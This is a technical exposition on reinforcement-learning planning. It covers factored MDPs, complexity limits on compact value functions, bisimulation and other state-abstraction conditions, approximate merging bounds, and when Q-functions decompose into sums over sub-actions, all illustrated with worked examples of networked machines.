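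An alternative to the linear program is to look one step ahead, replace the result with the nearest sum of basis functions, and repeat. Koller and Parr's 1999 algorithm does this for a fixed policy. When the planner also improves the policy at each round, choosing the nearest sum by least squares, as is usual, can make the weights grow without limit. Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *Factored Value Iteration Converges*, guarantee convergence by rescaling the replacement step so that it never increases the largest difference between two value functions. They also run the algorithm on a sample of states whose size is polynomial in the size of the problem's description. The final error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error from applying the replacement step to the optimal value function. This bound is useful only when the basis functions fit very well. For the unattended ring of four with single-machine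 functions, the replacement is off by at least 3.1, so the bound is at least 31, although no state is worth more than 21.3.

### How well it works

Guestrin and colleagues tested their planners on networks of several shapes, including stars, rings and rings of rings. The largest problems had more than 10⁴⁰ states. Running time grew polynomially with the number of machines, and a cubic curve fitted the running times for the one-way ring.

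The resulting policies are harder to evaluate, because the authors could compute the true optimum only for networks of up to ten machines. On stars with a server and up to six clients, single-machine functions gave values that were off by 12%, but the policy was optimal. On a one-way ring of eight machines, functions for neighbouring pairs gave values that were off by about 10%, and the policy was 6% worse than optimal. A policy can be much better than the value function it comes from, because it only has to rank the actions correctly.

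For larger networks they measured the Bellman error, the largest gap between a state's estimated value and the value computed by looking one step ahead. It rose very slowly with the number of states. The loss of the resulting policy is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times this error, or 38 times at their discount factor of 0.95, so the policy can still be fairly poor when the Bellman error is small.

They also compared the linear program with a version of policy iteration that has stronger guarantees. With the same basis functions, policy iteration tended to find better policies. But the linear program was so much faster that it could use basis functions of three neighbouring machines, and it then found better policies than policy iteration in less time.

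The main alternative is the tree-structured approach that Boutilier and colleagues began. It stores the value function as a decision tree that tests one variable at a time, and states that reach the same leaf share a value. Hoey, St. Aubin and colleagues replaced the trees with decision diagrams, whose branches can merge, and planned in problems with up to 63 million states. An approximate version, Apricodd, limits the diagram's size by giving one value to some states whose values differ.

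A tree with k leaves can represent at most k different values, while a weighted sum of k yes-or-no functions can represent up to 2^k. Boutilier and colleagues designed two test problems, each with n yes-or-no variables and a reward only when all of them are true. In Linear, a tree with n + 1 leaves can represent the exact value function. In Expon, setting a variable to true requires all the earlier ones to be true and resets them to false, so the best policy goes through the states in binary counting order. Each state is then a different number of steps from the reward, and with ten variables the value function takes 1,024 different values, which requires a tree with 1,024 leaves.

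| Problem | Apricodd | Sum of local functions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | polynomial time, the faster of the two | polynomial time, same policy |
| Expon | exponential time | polynomial time, optimal policy |
| Network with three variables per machine, up to 4–5 machines | similar | similar |
| The same network, more machines | much slower, and the policies get worse | faster, better policies |

Guestrin and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, but two of its developers helped them tune Apricodd. Trees have the advantage that the algorithm finds the structure while solving the problem, whereas a weighted sum requires someone to guess good basis functions first.

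The two kinds of structure can also work together. In one network that Guestrin and colleagues studied, every machine can influence a central server, but at each step the server receives a packet from only one of them. A table for the server has to cover every combination of machine states, so planning with tables took exponential time. When they wrote the same model as a list of rules such as "if the selected machine is 3 and machine 3 is dead", planning took polynomial time. On a plain star network, where the tables are small, the rules only added overhead.

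### When no compact answer exists

None of these planners is guaranteed to find a good policy for every factored MDP, and there are strong reasons to think that no efficient planner could be. Researchers already knew that computing an optimal policy from a factored description is intractable in general. But that left open the possibility that every factored MDP has a compact optimal policy that is hard to find, just as a three-colouring of a map is short to write down but may take very long to find.

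*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) shows that this is almost certainly false. The proof starts from a game in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier, who has a limited computer and a coin, that a statement is true. The verifier flips coins to produce challenges, the prover answers, and after a polynomial number of rounds the verifier accepts or rejects. Some way of answering always succeeds if the statement is true, and every way of answering almost always fails if it is false. Such games can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

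The verifier's memory becomes the state of an MDP, with one state variable per bit. A computer changes its memory locally, so each bit's next value depends on a small, fixed number of current bits, its parents. The prover becomes the agent, which can send a 0 or a 1 at each step. The only reward comes when the verifier accepts. That reward depends on a single bit and is scaled to cancel the discounting, so the value of the best policy equals the probability that the best possible prover convinces the verifier.

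If these MDPs all had compact good policies, a small circuit could settle PSPACE questions by playing the game a few times with such a policy in place of the all-powerful prover. Complexity theorists widely believe that small circuits can't settle some PSPACE questions. If they are right, infinitely many of these MDPs have no compact good policy. Allender and colleagues count any polynomial-size circuit as compact, which covers decision trees, weighted sums and neural networks of that size. The result also rules out compact policies that collect only a polynomially small fraction of the best possible reward. It rules out compact optimal value functions too, because an agent that had one could choose its actions by looking one step ahead.

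This theorem describes the worst case. The MDPs in its proof imitate arbitrary computations, in which changing one bit can change everything that follows. In the ring of machines, by contrast, influences fade. But the theorem means that sparse parents alone cannot justify assuming that a value function is compact. That assumption needs separate evidence, such as a small Bellman error.

Later papers find the same gap in weaker models of computation. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, describe a broad class of MDPs whose transitions and rewards can be computed by small constant-depth circuits, but whose optimal Q-functions require exponentially large circuits at constant depth. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) encodes the logic problem 3-SAT in an MDP with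 equally simple transitions and rewards, which makes the optimal policy and value function NP-hard to compute.

### What buys polynomial time

Planning can be hard even when the value function is compact. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) considers problems in which the optimal value is exactly a weighted sum of known features, and the agent doesn't know the weights. It shows, by a reduction from 3-SAT, that learning to act well can still take exponential time.

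*Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* avoids this result by adding locality. It assumes that the optimal value function at every step of an episode is exactly a weighted sum of known basis functions, each depending on a few variables, and that the algorithm is given an elimination order that keeps the intermediate tables small. For any candidate set of weights, variable elimination then finds a violated inequality or confirms that there is none. This check is enough for the ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm for such programs, to find the right weights in polynomial time.

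The algorithm has to plan optimistically over a range of plausible models, which normally means multiplying unknown probabilities together. It avoids the multiplication by estimating the joint probabilities of each small group of variables directly. The variables' next values therefore don't have to be independent given the current state, as they do in an ordinary factored MDP. In the paper's example, objects move randomly on a grid and can't share a square, so an object in one square makes the neighbouring squares more likely to be empty. However, the regret bound is larger than Osband and Van Roy's by a factor of √J, where J is again the number of rows in a table.

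The guarantee is restrictive because it requires an exact fit. If doing nothing is the only action, the unattended ring's value function is also its optimal one, and that function is not a sum of single-machine or neighbouring-pair functions. The guarantee doesn't cover approximate fits, the case Koller and Parr described.

*Lifted Forward Planning in Relational Factored Markov Decision Processes with Concurrent Actions* (2025) gets exact answers from a different kind of structure. When many objects are interchangeable, it is enough to track how many are in each condition. Thirty identical, unconnected machines have about a billion states but only 31 possible counts of working machines. The paper's planner, Foreplan, runs in time polynomial in the number of objects, even when the agent acts on many of them at once, but exponential in the number of properties that are linked together. A faster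 version uses Guestrin and colleagues' approximation. Counting is not enough for the ring, because two working machines are worth 6.5 if they are neighbours and 5.3 if they are not.

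## When can states and actions be merged without loss?

A state abstraction is a map φ that sends several states to one abstract state. Foreplan's counting is one such map, and it is lossless when the machines are interchangeable but not on the ring. Whether a merge is lossless depends on what the merged states have in common.

Planning with merged states requires rewards and transition probabilities for those states. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) computes them as weighted averages over the original states in each group, with weights that sum to 1. The choice of weights can affect the merged problem unless the states in each group behave identically.

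### States that behave alike

Bisimulation (model-irrelevance) is the strictest standard in common use. Under it, two states may merge only if no sequence of actions would ever reveal a difference that matters for reward. Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, give the version by Givan, Dean and Greig (2003), which consists of two equations. States s and t may share a class if, for every action a and every class C,

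R(s, a) = R(t, a)

Σ_{s′ ∈ C} P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_{s′ ∈ C} P(s′ | t, a)

The second equation compares only the total probability of landing in each class, so s and t may lead to different states as long as those states are in the same class.

Merging states under these conditions loses nothing because the merged states have the same best value. The proof is by induction on the number of steps remaining. With zero steps remaining, every value is zero, so the claim holds. Now suppose all states in each class have the same best value with k steps remaining. With k + 1 steps remaining, the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average of the k-step values over classes. Both parts are the same for any two states s and t in the same class, so their best values are the same too. The claim therefore holds for any number of steps.

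Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, find the coarsest such grouping by repeatedly splitting blocks of states. They start by putting all states with the same rewards into one block, then split any block whose states differ in their chance of moving into some block. When no block is left to split, the blocks form a bisimulation, and they prove that the coarsest one is unique.

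Their example has three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, and gives a reward of 1 whenever A is true. While A is true, its chance of staying true is fixed. While A is false, its chance of becoming true depends on B. B is true with probability 0.7 at each step, regardless of the previous state, and C depends on B and on its own previous value. The algorithm starts with two blocks, "A true" and "A false". The states in "A false" have different chances of moving to "A true", so the algorithm splits that block by the value of B, then stops because no block needs further splitting. This reduces the eight states to three blocks, which ignore C and distinguish the values of B only when A is false.

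### Weaker reasons to merge

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) ordered the main kinds of state abstraction from the strictest condition to the loosest, so that an abstraction that meets one condition also meets all the looser ones. Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarises what happens when an agent plans on the merged problem or learns there with Q-learning. Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values and, after each step, moves one entry towards the reward plus the discounted best value of the next state.

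| Merged states share | Planning on the merged problem | Q-learning on the merged problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions to classes (model-irrelevance) | optimal | converges, optimal |
| Q-values under every policy (Q^π-irrelevance) | optimal | converges, optimal |
| Optimal Q-values of all actions (Q*-irrelevance) | optimal | converges, optimal |
| The best action and its value (a*-irrelevance) | optimal | may not converge, but its greedy policy is optimal |
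| The best action only (π*-irrelevance) | can be suboptimal | can converge to a suboptimal policy |

The following example shows how the top two rows, bisimulation and Q^π-irrelevance, differ. From state u, the agent moves to a state that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. From state v, it moves with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 2 or to one that gives 0, and either one ends the episode. States u and v have the same value under every policy, but their transitions differ, so Q^π-irrelevance merges them and bisimulation does not.

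Walsh and colleagues use a grid world to show how Q*-irrelevance and a*-irrelevance differ. The state consists of the agent's X and Y position, a colour and a counter, and the last two take d values each. One action advances the counter for a penalty of 1. Another advances the colour, for a penalty that rises with the current colour number. Neither helps the agent reach its goal. Q*-irrelevance drops the counter but keeps the colour, because the colour changes the Q-value of the colour action even though that action is never the best one. a*-irrelevance drops the colour as well, since only the best action's value has to match. The number of states then no longer depends on d, whereas in the full problem it grows with d².

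This also explains why Q-learning may not converge under a*-irrelevance. The estimate for the colour action averages over the colours in which the agent has recently tried it, so it drifts as behaviour changes but converges under a fixed behaviour policy. The drift doesn't harm the final policy, because the best action's value is the same across each group.

In the same grid, π*-irrelevance keeps only X, and planning then goes wrong. A simpler example shows why. An agent can walk left to a room where pressing a button gives a reward of 10, or right to a room where pressing a button gives 1. It also receives 1 for walking right. Pressing is the best action in both rooms, so π*-irrelevance merges them. At γ = 0.9, going left is worth 9 and going right is worth 1.9. In the merged problem, both rooms have the same value whatever weights one uses, so the planner goes right for the extra 1 and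 loses 7.1. The merged problem can still represent the optimal policy (go left, then press), but as Abel notes, being able to represent a good policy is necessary and not sufficient for finding it.

The looser conditions depend on which states share optimal Q-values, and finding that out requires solving the problem first. Walsh and colleagues respond that this work can be worthwhile if its results are reused across problems. Their algorithm solves a sample of small problems, finds which variables the abstraction needs in each, and keeps every variable needed in at least one. It drops the rest in larger problems of the same family. The guarantee requires a large sample, since a small sample may miss a variable that matters only in rare problems.

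### Dropping a variable

Leaving out a state variable is also an abstraction, since it merges all states that differ only in that variable. In Abel's example, an agent has to reach the far end of a wide, empty hallway. Its sideways position does not affect its progress or reward, so a grid N cells wide and M cells long shrinks to M states.

In a factored MDP, one can often read off which variables to drop, without solving anything:

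1. Start with the set Z of variables that the reward uses.
2. Add every parent, under any action, of every variable in Z.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing new.

Keeping only the variables in Z is a bisimulation. To prove it, take two states x and y that agree on Z. Their rewards are equal because the reward uses only variables in Z. A class C is one assignment of values c to the variables in Z, and the chance of landing in it is

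P(C | x, a) = ∏_{i ∈ Z} P(cᵢ | parents of i, a) × Σ ∏_{j ∉ Z} P(xⱼ′ | parents of j, a)

The sum runs over every combination of next values for the dropped variables, so it equals 1. The remaining factors depend only on the parents of variables in Z. Those parents are all in Z, because the procedure stops only when there are no more to add, so x and y agree on them. Therefore P(C | x, a) = P(C | y, a), and both equations hold. If the model has same-step arrows, like the one from spilled coffee to lost mail, the proof still works as long as step 2 also adds the same-step parents.

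Suppose thirty machines form a one-way chain and only machine 10 earns money. Z starts as {10}. Machine 10's parents are itself and machine 9, so 9 joins Z, then 8, and so on down to machine 1, which has no machine before it. The final Z contains only machines 1 to 10, because failures in the twenty machines downstream don't affect the reward. This reduces about a billion states to 1,024.

The saving depends on which machines give reward. If only machine 1 does, two states are enough. If machine 30 does, no machine can be left out. In the ring, if one machine gives reward, all the others must be kept, however far away they are and however weak their influence. If several machines in the chain give reward, one could also run the procedure once for each and get several smaller problems, but adding up their answers needs a separate justification.

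Dearden and Boutilier used an early form of this procedure in the 1990s. Dean and Givan show that it gives the same result as their splitting algorithm when that algorithm can split only on whole variables. This restriction can leave more states than necessary. In the example with A, B and C, the procedure keeps A and B, which gives four states when three are enough. The result also depends on how the model is written, because the procedure adds a parent variable even when its arrow makes no numerical difference. In the grid world, the colour appears in a cost, so the procedure keeps it and drops only the counter.

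### Merging actions as well

Dropping machines 11 through 30 from the chain still leaves 31 actions, but rebooting any of those machines now has the same effect as doing nothing. Merging those 20 reboots with the do-nothing action leaves 11 actions.

In the ring, the useful merges depend on the state. Suppose only machine 1 is down in one state and only machine 2 is down in another. The two states are the same up to a rotation, so they should count as one. But bisimulation keeps them separate, because "reboot machine 1" repairs the first network and does nothing for the second. Merging them requires matching "reboot machine 1" in the first state with "reboot machine 2" in the second.

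An MDP homomorphism, a notion due to Ravindran and Barto, allows this. As Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, define it, there is one map e from states to abstract states and, for each state s, a map g_s from actions to abstract actions. For every state, action and abstract state C, it must satisfy

r′(e(s), g_s(a)) = r(s, a)

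P′(C | e(s), g_s(a)) = Σ_{s′ ∈ C} P(s′ | s, a)

These are the bisimulation equations with relabelled actions. To use the solution, the agent looks up the best abstract action for e(s) and takes any action that g_s maps to it.

For the ring of four, rotation merges the 16 states into 6, which are the six rows of the earlier table of values, and the 80 state-action pairs into 22. With thirty machines, it merges the billion states into about 36 million. Rotation cannot reduce the number of states by more than a factor of thirty, because each state has at most thirty rotated copies. Dropping variables from the chain reduces the number far more when it works at all.

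Rosas (2026) argues in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* that such state-dependent matches are common. In walking, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted. Merging only states can't express this correspondence between actions.

Actions can also be merged over time into options, or skills. An option is a policy together with a rule for where it may start and a probability of stopping in each state. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel et al., 2020) identifies four classes of combined state and action abstraction that can still represent a nearly optimal policy. Each option in the paper belongs to one abstract state and runs until the agent leaves that state. Replacing the original actions with options may make good policies impossible to express, while keeping both gives the agent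 more to search through.

Huang and colleagues apply bisimulation to skills. Two states may merge if the same skills are available in both and if each skill has the same expected discounted reward and the same discounted chance of ending in each class of merged states. They prove that any merge valid for a set of skills stays valid when the agent chains those skills into longer ones, so longer skills allow merges that are at least as coarse. For example, a driver who plans turn by turn has to track the current lane, but one whose skill is "drive to the shop" does not. On simulated navigation tasks, the planner's state held less information as skills got longer. On a harder set of navigation and manipulation tasks, their method ranked second on average against six learners that don't plan with a model. The optimality guarantee covers only policies that choose among the given skills, so a poor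 set of skills can still lead to a poor result.

### States that are only nearly alike

Exact matches are rare outside designed examples. If one machine has a 0.95 chance of staying up and another 0.949, no exact rule based on their transitions will merge them. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, bound the cost of merging anyway, with rewards between 0 and 1. If the optimal Q-values of merged states differ by at most ε for every action, the merged problem's best policy loses at most

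2ε / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.9 this bound is 200ε. No value exceeds 10, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05, which is half a percent of the largest possible value.

Their bound for states with similar models is much weaker. If ε is the largest difference in any single reward or transition probability, the loss is at most 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of original states. For the ring of four, ε would have to be below about 0.0003 for the bound to be informative. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) quotes a tighter version that uses the number of abstract states and has (1 − γ)² in the denominator. With six abstract states, the threshold rises to about 0.009.

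The state count appears because ε, like Δ_P in the work of Lu and colleagues, limits each probability separately. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, recommend measuring the summed difference instead. If merged states differ by at most ε_R in reward and ε_P in summed transition probability to classes, the simulation argument gives a loss of at most

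2ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_P / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.9 this is 20ε_R + 90ε_P, however many states there are.

Approximate merging, unlike exact merging, can also require a choice about which states to group. Suppose three states have optimal values of 5.00, 5.04 and 5.08, and the tolerance is 0.05. The middle state can merge with either neighbour, but all three can't merge because the outer two differ by 0.08. With many states and actions these choices interact, and Even-Dar and Mansour prove that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is NP-hard, even when the full table is available. Checking whether two given MDPs are exactly equivalent takes polynomial time.

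Merging states only when their Q-values for each action round up to the same multiple of 0.05 avoids this problem, because it fixes the groups. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* calls abstractions with this property transitive and shows that the best one can be computed efficiently. However, rounding can separate states whose values are close. Here the three values round to 5.00, 5.05 and 5.10, so no states merge, although two could have.

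Dean and Givan's algorithm finds the coarsest bisimulation from a full table with at most as many splits as the bisimulation has blocks. Finding it from a factored description is NP-hard, even if the bisimulation itself has a short description, because it is hard to keep the logical formulas that describe the blocks in their simplest form. Splitting by whole variables avoids this problem, which is a good reason to accept four states instead of three.

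How coarse a merge should be also depends on how far learning has got. Rosas proves that the error in an agent's value estimates is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the merged problem. The abstraction error measures how different the merged states are when each action is compared with its closest match in the other state. While the learning error is much larger, a finer abstraction would help little, so the agent should start with a coarse abstraction and refine it once the learning error falls to the size of the abstraction error.

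To get a smooth range of abstractions, Rosas borrows from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. The method chooses a probabilistic map from states and actions to abstract ones by minimising

I(S̄; S) + λ I(Ā; S, A | S̄) + β × distortion

The first term is the information that the abstract state S̄ keeps about the real state S. The second is the information that the abstract action Ā adds about the real state and action. Distortion is the average difference in reward and in next-state distribution between a state-action pair and the pair that stands in for it. Abstractions become finer as β grows. In small tabular problems and a version of the administrator's network, the method stayed close to optimal after discarding much of the information about states and actions. But it needs an estimate of the distortion before it starts, and a good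 estimate requires much of what a learner is trying to learn.

The right resolution can also differ between parts of the state space. *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (Nayyar, Shah and Srivastava, 2025) presents a method that starts with a single abstract state and splits it wherever value estimates disagree most. For a robot moving through an office, the method learns precise movement distances near obstacles and coarse ones in open space.

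### When merged states hide the past

The bounds for approximate merging compare a policy found by planning with the optimal policy. A learner that sees only abstract states has a further problem, because its observations may no longer have the Markov property.

*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh et al., 2021) gives an example with four states, two actions and deterministic transitions. It merges two of the states into one abstract state, B. If the agent acts at random, the first action leads from B to abstract state A half the time. But if the agent has just come from A by the second action, the first always leads back to A, so the current abstract state doesn't contain all the relevant information. No fixed length of memory is enough either, because the agent can repeat an action in B any number of times without changing which of the two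 states it is in.

The weights cause the problem. The probability of one half assumes that the agent is in each of the two hidden states equally often, but how often it is in each depends on its behaviour. The merged problem therefore changes as the policy improves. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that learners with a guaranteed limit on their mistakes in the original problem can make arbitrarily many in the merged one. Merges that hold only under the current policy have a related weakness, since they need updating whenever the policy changes.

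Starre and colleagues find that merging states can also make an agent's samples dependent on each other. When an agent leaves an abstract state and later returns, the hidden state it returns to can depend on where it went. Standard bounds on how quickly estimated probabilities become accurate assume independent samples, so they use a bound for martingales instead, a kind of sequence in which each step may depend on earlier ones. This lets them extend the guarantee of R-MAX, an algorithm that assumes the best possible reward for anything it has rarely tried. If merged states have similar models, the agent gets close to optimal in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of abstract states, up to an error that depends on how different the models are.

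An agent doesn't always need the Markov property to act well. In the coin-flip example, merging u and v makes the next abstract state less predictable, but the value of each action is still correct. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves bounds on the loss for maps of states and actions whose merged process is not Markov, extending earlier results for states alone. The Markov property matters more to an agent that plans with a learned model, because it needs correct predictions as well as correct values.

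Zhao and colleagues instead treat an abstract state as a probability distribution over real states, and require that one step of the real dynamics turns any mixture of these distributions into another such mixture. The weights in each distribution then remain correct over time. For example, suppose a machine is up or down at random with equal chances at every step, and gives a reward of 2 when it is up. Bisimulation keeps the two states apart because their rewards differ. Merging them with equal weights satisfies the condition, since a half-and-half mixture stays half-and-half. At γ = 0.9 the merged state has a value of 10, the average of the true values, 9 for down and 11 for up.

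Zhao and colleagues prove that if every policy has a matching abstract policy of this kind, an optimal policy in one problem is optimal in the other. Going from the abstract problem to the real one also requires every real state to have some weight in some abstract state. Otherwise, a policy could act badly in states with no weight and still look optimal in the merged problem. Where no exact match exists, Zhao and colleagues fit the closest one by least squares and bound the resulting error.

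## When does state abstraction justify splitting a problem into independent parts?

Splitting a problem requires a separate state abstraction for each sub-action. If no other sub-action affects a sub-action's abstract state, and the total reward is a sum of one reward per sub-action, then the Q-function is also a sum, and each term is the Q-function of a smaller problem. This holds even if the same random events affect several of the smaller problems.

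### Problems that run side by side

The simplest case is a fully separable MDP, such as the four disconnected machines with one operator each. The machines' Q-functions sum to the Q-function of the whole MDP, which Tang and colleagues prove by induction on the number of steps. For two machines, Q^(h)(s, a) is the expected discounted reward over the next h steps.

For h = 1 this is the immediate reward, r₁(s₁, a₁) + r₂(s₂, a₂), which is already a sum. Now suppose the claim holds for h steps. The h-step value of a state averages over the operators' actions:

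V^(h)(s) = Σ_{a₁,a₂} π₁(a₁ | s₁) π₂(a₂ | s₂) [ Q₁^(h)(s₁, a₁) + Q₂^(h)(s₂, a₂) ] = V₁^(h)(s₁) + V₂^(h)(s₂)

In the part with Q₁, the probabilities of a₂ sum to 1 and drop out, and the same happens to a₁ in the part with Q₂. Averaging over next states works in the same way, because each machine's transition probabilities also sum to 1. Adding the immediate reward gives

Q^(h+1)(s, a) = Σ_d [ r_d(s_d, a_d) + γ Σ_{s_d′} P_d(s_d′ | s_d, a_d) V_d^(h)(s_d′) ]

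Each bracket is one machine's own (h+1)-step Q-function, so the claim holds for every h. As h grows, the contribution of rewards beyond step h goes to zero, so the full Q-functions also add.

### One abstraction per sub-action

This proof needs a state that comes in labelled parts, which a patient's state, for example, does not. The main theorem of Tang and colleagues removes that requirement. Let the action have D sub-actions, and suppose there are D different state abstractions φ₁, …, φ_D, one per sub-action. Write z_d = φ_d(s) and z_d′ = φ_d(s′), and let φ(s) be the whole list (z₁, …, z_D). The theorem has three conditions, which must hold for all s, a and s′:

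Transitions: Σ_{s̃ : φ(s̃) = φ(s′)} P(s̃ | s, a) = ∏_d p_d(z_d′ | z_d, a_d)

Rewards: R(s, a) = Σ_d r_d(z_d, a_d)

Policy: π(a | s) = ∏_d π_d(a_d | z_d)

If some functions p_d, r_d and π_d satisfy them, then Q^π(s, a) = Σ_d q_d(s, a_d).

The proof is the same induction with one extra step. States with the same list of abstract values have the same h-step value, so we can add up their probabilities before taking the expectation over next states. The transition condition makes this sum a product, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

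Tang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that moves diagonally. One sub-action chooses left or right and the other chooses down or up. Moving right from horizontal position 0 leads to position 1 and gives a reward of 1, while moving left changes nothing. Once the agent reaches position 1, its horizontal position stays fixed and gives no more reward. Vertical moves work the same way, with up in place of right and down in place of left. The example has five states, which are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), with the horizontal position first, and a twin of (0,1). Moving up-left from (0,0) leads to (0,1) with probability p and to the twin otherwise.

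Five is prime, so these states can't be all the combinations of two variables, but the abstractions still exist. One keeps only the horizontal position, which is 0 for (0,0), (0,1) and the twin. The other keeps only the vertical position, which is 1 for (0,1), the twin and (1,1). The chance of moving up-left from (0,0) to either (0,1) or the twin is p + (1 − p) = 1, as the two chains require.

Take the policy that moves right and down from every state, at γ = 0.9. From (0,0), the four Q-values are:

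| | Down (0) | Up (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Left (0.9)** | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| **Right (1)** | 1 | 2 |

The numbers in brackets are the separate values of the sub-actions, and each cell is the sum of its row and column values. Left is worth 0.9 because the agent will move right one step later.

The policy condition matters. Suppose the agent moves right from (0,1) but always left from the twin, where moving left keeps it in place. With p = 0.5, up-left from (0,0) is worth only 1.45. The other three values stay the same, so no sum fits all four. A policy that treats the twins differently uses information that the abstractions discard.

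### The factors need to exist, but a learner need not know them

A learner can fit one table for each sub-action, indexed by the raw state, without specifying φ. If suitable abstractions exist, the true Q-function has that form. Tang and colleagues count the free parameters as |S|(Σ_d |A_d| − D + 1), where |S| is the number of states and |A_d| the number of options for sub-action d. For four disconnected machines with four switches, this reduces 256 Q-values to 80 free parameters. A learner that also knows which machine belongs to which switch needs only 16, because each machine has two states and two settings. Knowing the factors still saves data, and it saves more as the number of states grows.

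The theorem guarantees that a sum can represent the true Q-function, but a learner may still fail to find it. Suppose a learner has every value right except that it overrates state (1,1) by 1. When it next updates (0,0), its target for up-right is 0.9 too high and the other three are correct. No sum fits those four targets, so the learner must spread the error over all four actions. A learner that knows the factors avoids this problem because its value estimates are always sums over abstract states, and a one-step update of such a sum produces another. Tang and colleagues say that methods like Q-learning need this stronger property, called completeness, to converge. They leave open how their form of the Q-function interacts with learning.

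### The smaller problem behind the sum

The transition and reward conditions make the joint map φ a bisimulation. If two states have the same list of abstract values, the right sides of both equations are the same for them, so they have equal rewards and an equal chance of entering each class under every action. Merging such states gives a product of D small MDPs. In the five-state example, the merged problem has four states, one for each pair of positions.

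The conditions also limit which combinations of abstract values can have no corresponding real state. In the transition condition, the probabilities on the left side add up to 1 over the classes that exist, and the products on the right add up to 1 over all combinations of abstract values. Any combination that the small problems could reach together must therefore correspond to at least one real state. If the example had no state (1,1), the condition would fail, because the two chains reach that pair of positions when the agent moves up-right from (0,0).

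This map is also an MDP homomorphism that leaves the actions unchanged. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) restates Ravindran and Barto's theorem that an optimal policy for the smaller problem can be converted into an optimal policy for the original. It adds a later result that converting other policies this way also preserves their value functions.

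One can therefore look for the best policy in the product problem. Let V_d* be the best value function of small problem d, and try their sum as the best value function of the whole. The optimality equation then requires

Σ_d V_d*(z_d) = max_a Σ_d [ r_d(z_d, a_d) + γ Σ_{z_d′} p_d(z_d′ | z_d, a_d) V_d*(z_d′) ]

Each bracket depends on only one sub-action. If every combination of sub-actions is allowed, one can maximize the brackets separately, and the maximum of bracket d is V_d*(z_d) by definition. The optimality equation has only one solution, so the sum of the V_d* is the optimal value function. The best joint action combines the best sub-actions, and Q* is the sum of the small problems' Q* functions. The policy condition need not be a separate assumption, because an optimal policy meets it if it breaks ties by the same rule in every state with the same z_d.

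The argument fails at the maximization step when choosing an action in one problem restricts the choices in another. Singh and Cohn's *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes* shows that the sum of the separate optimal values is then only an upper bound on the optimal value of the combined problem. If no reward is negative, the largest of the separate values is a lower bound.

For example, suppose two disconnected machines are both down. A machine stays down until someone reboots it, then works forever and earns 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, a machine that is rebooted now is worth 9. Two operators can reboot both machines at once, for a total of 18. One administrator with a single reboot per step has to leave one machine waiting, which reduces that machine's value to 8.1 and the total to 17.1. This total lies between Singh and Cohn's lower bound of 9 and upper bound of 18.

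### Breaking the conditions one at a time

The conditions are sufficient, but Tang and colleagues show that none of them is necessary. The examples below, mostly theirs, leave out the twin and modify the two chains. With two choices for each sub-action, a sum fits at a given state exactly when the values of down-left and up-right add up to the same total as those of up-left and down-right. The table applies this test at (0,0) with γ = 0.9. The agent always moves up-right, except in the table's second row, where it moves up-left from (0,0).

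| Change | Down-left | Up-left | Down-right | Up-right | The two totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 | 3.8 and 3.8 |
| The agent moves left from (0,0) but right from (0,1) | 1.71 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 | 3.71 and 3.8 |
| Up-right from (0,1) leads back to (0,1) but still pays 1 | 1.8 | 10 | 1.9 | 2 | 3.8 and 11.9 |
| Up-right from (0,0) pays 1 instead of 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 and 3.8 |
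| Up-right from (0,1) leads back to (0,1) and pays 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 | 3.8 and 3.8 |

The second, third and fourth rows break the conditions on the policy, the transitions and the rewards respectively, and the sum fails in all three. The last row breaks two conditions, but the sum is exact again because the two errors cancel. The agent now stays in (0,1) forever and collects 0.1 per step, for a discounted return of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which is exactly what it would have received for moving on to (1,1).

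The policy condition also fails if the agent chooses left in (1,1) and right in (1,0), because these states have the same horizontal position. No value changes, since horizontal moves no longer do anything there. All three conditions now fail, but the sum is still exact in every state.

Tang and colleagues describe a different policy for their version of this example, moving up-left from (0,0) and up-right from (0,1), but that version doesn't work. Down-left from (0,0) is then worth 1.71, so the first total is 3.71, while the second is 3.8 or 2.9, depending on whether the agent moves up or down from (1,0). Their appendix lists the same policy on the unmodified chains, the second row of the table, as a case where the sum is wrong. The corrected example still shows that none of the conditions is necessary, as they claim.

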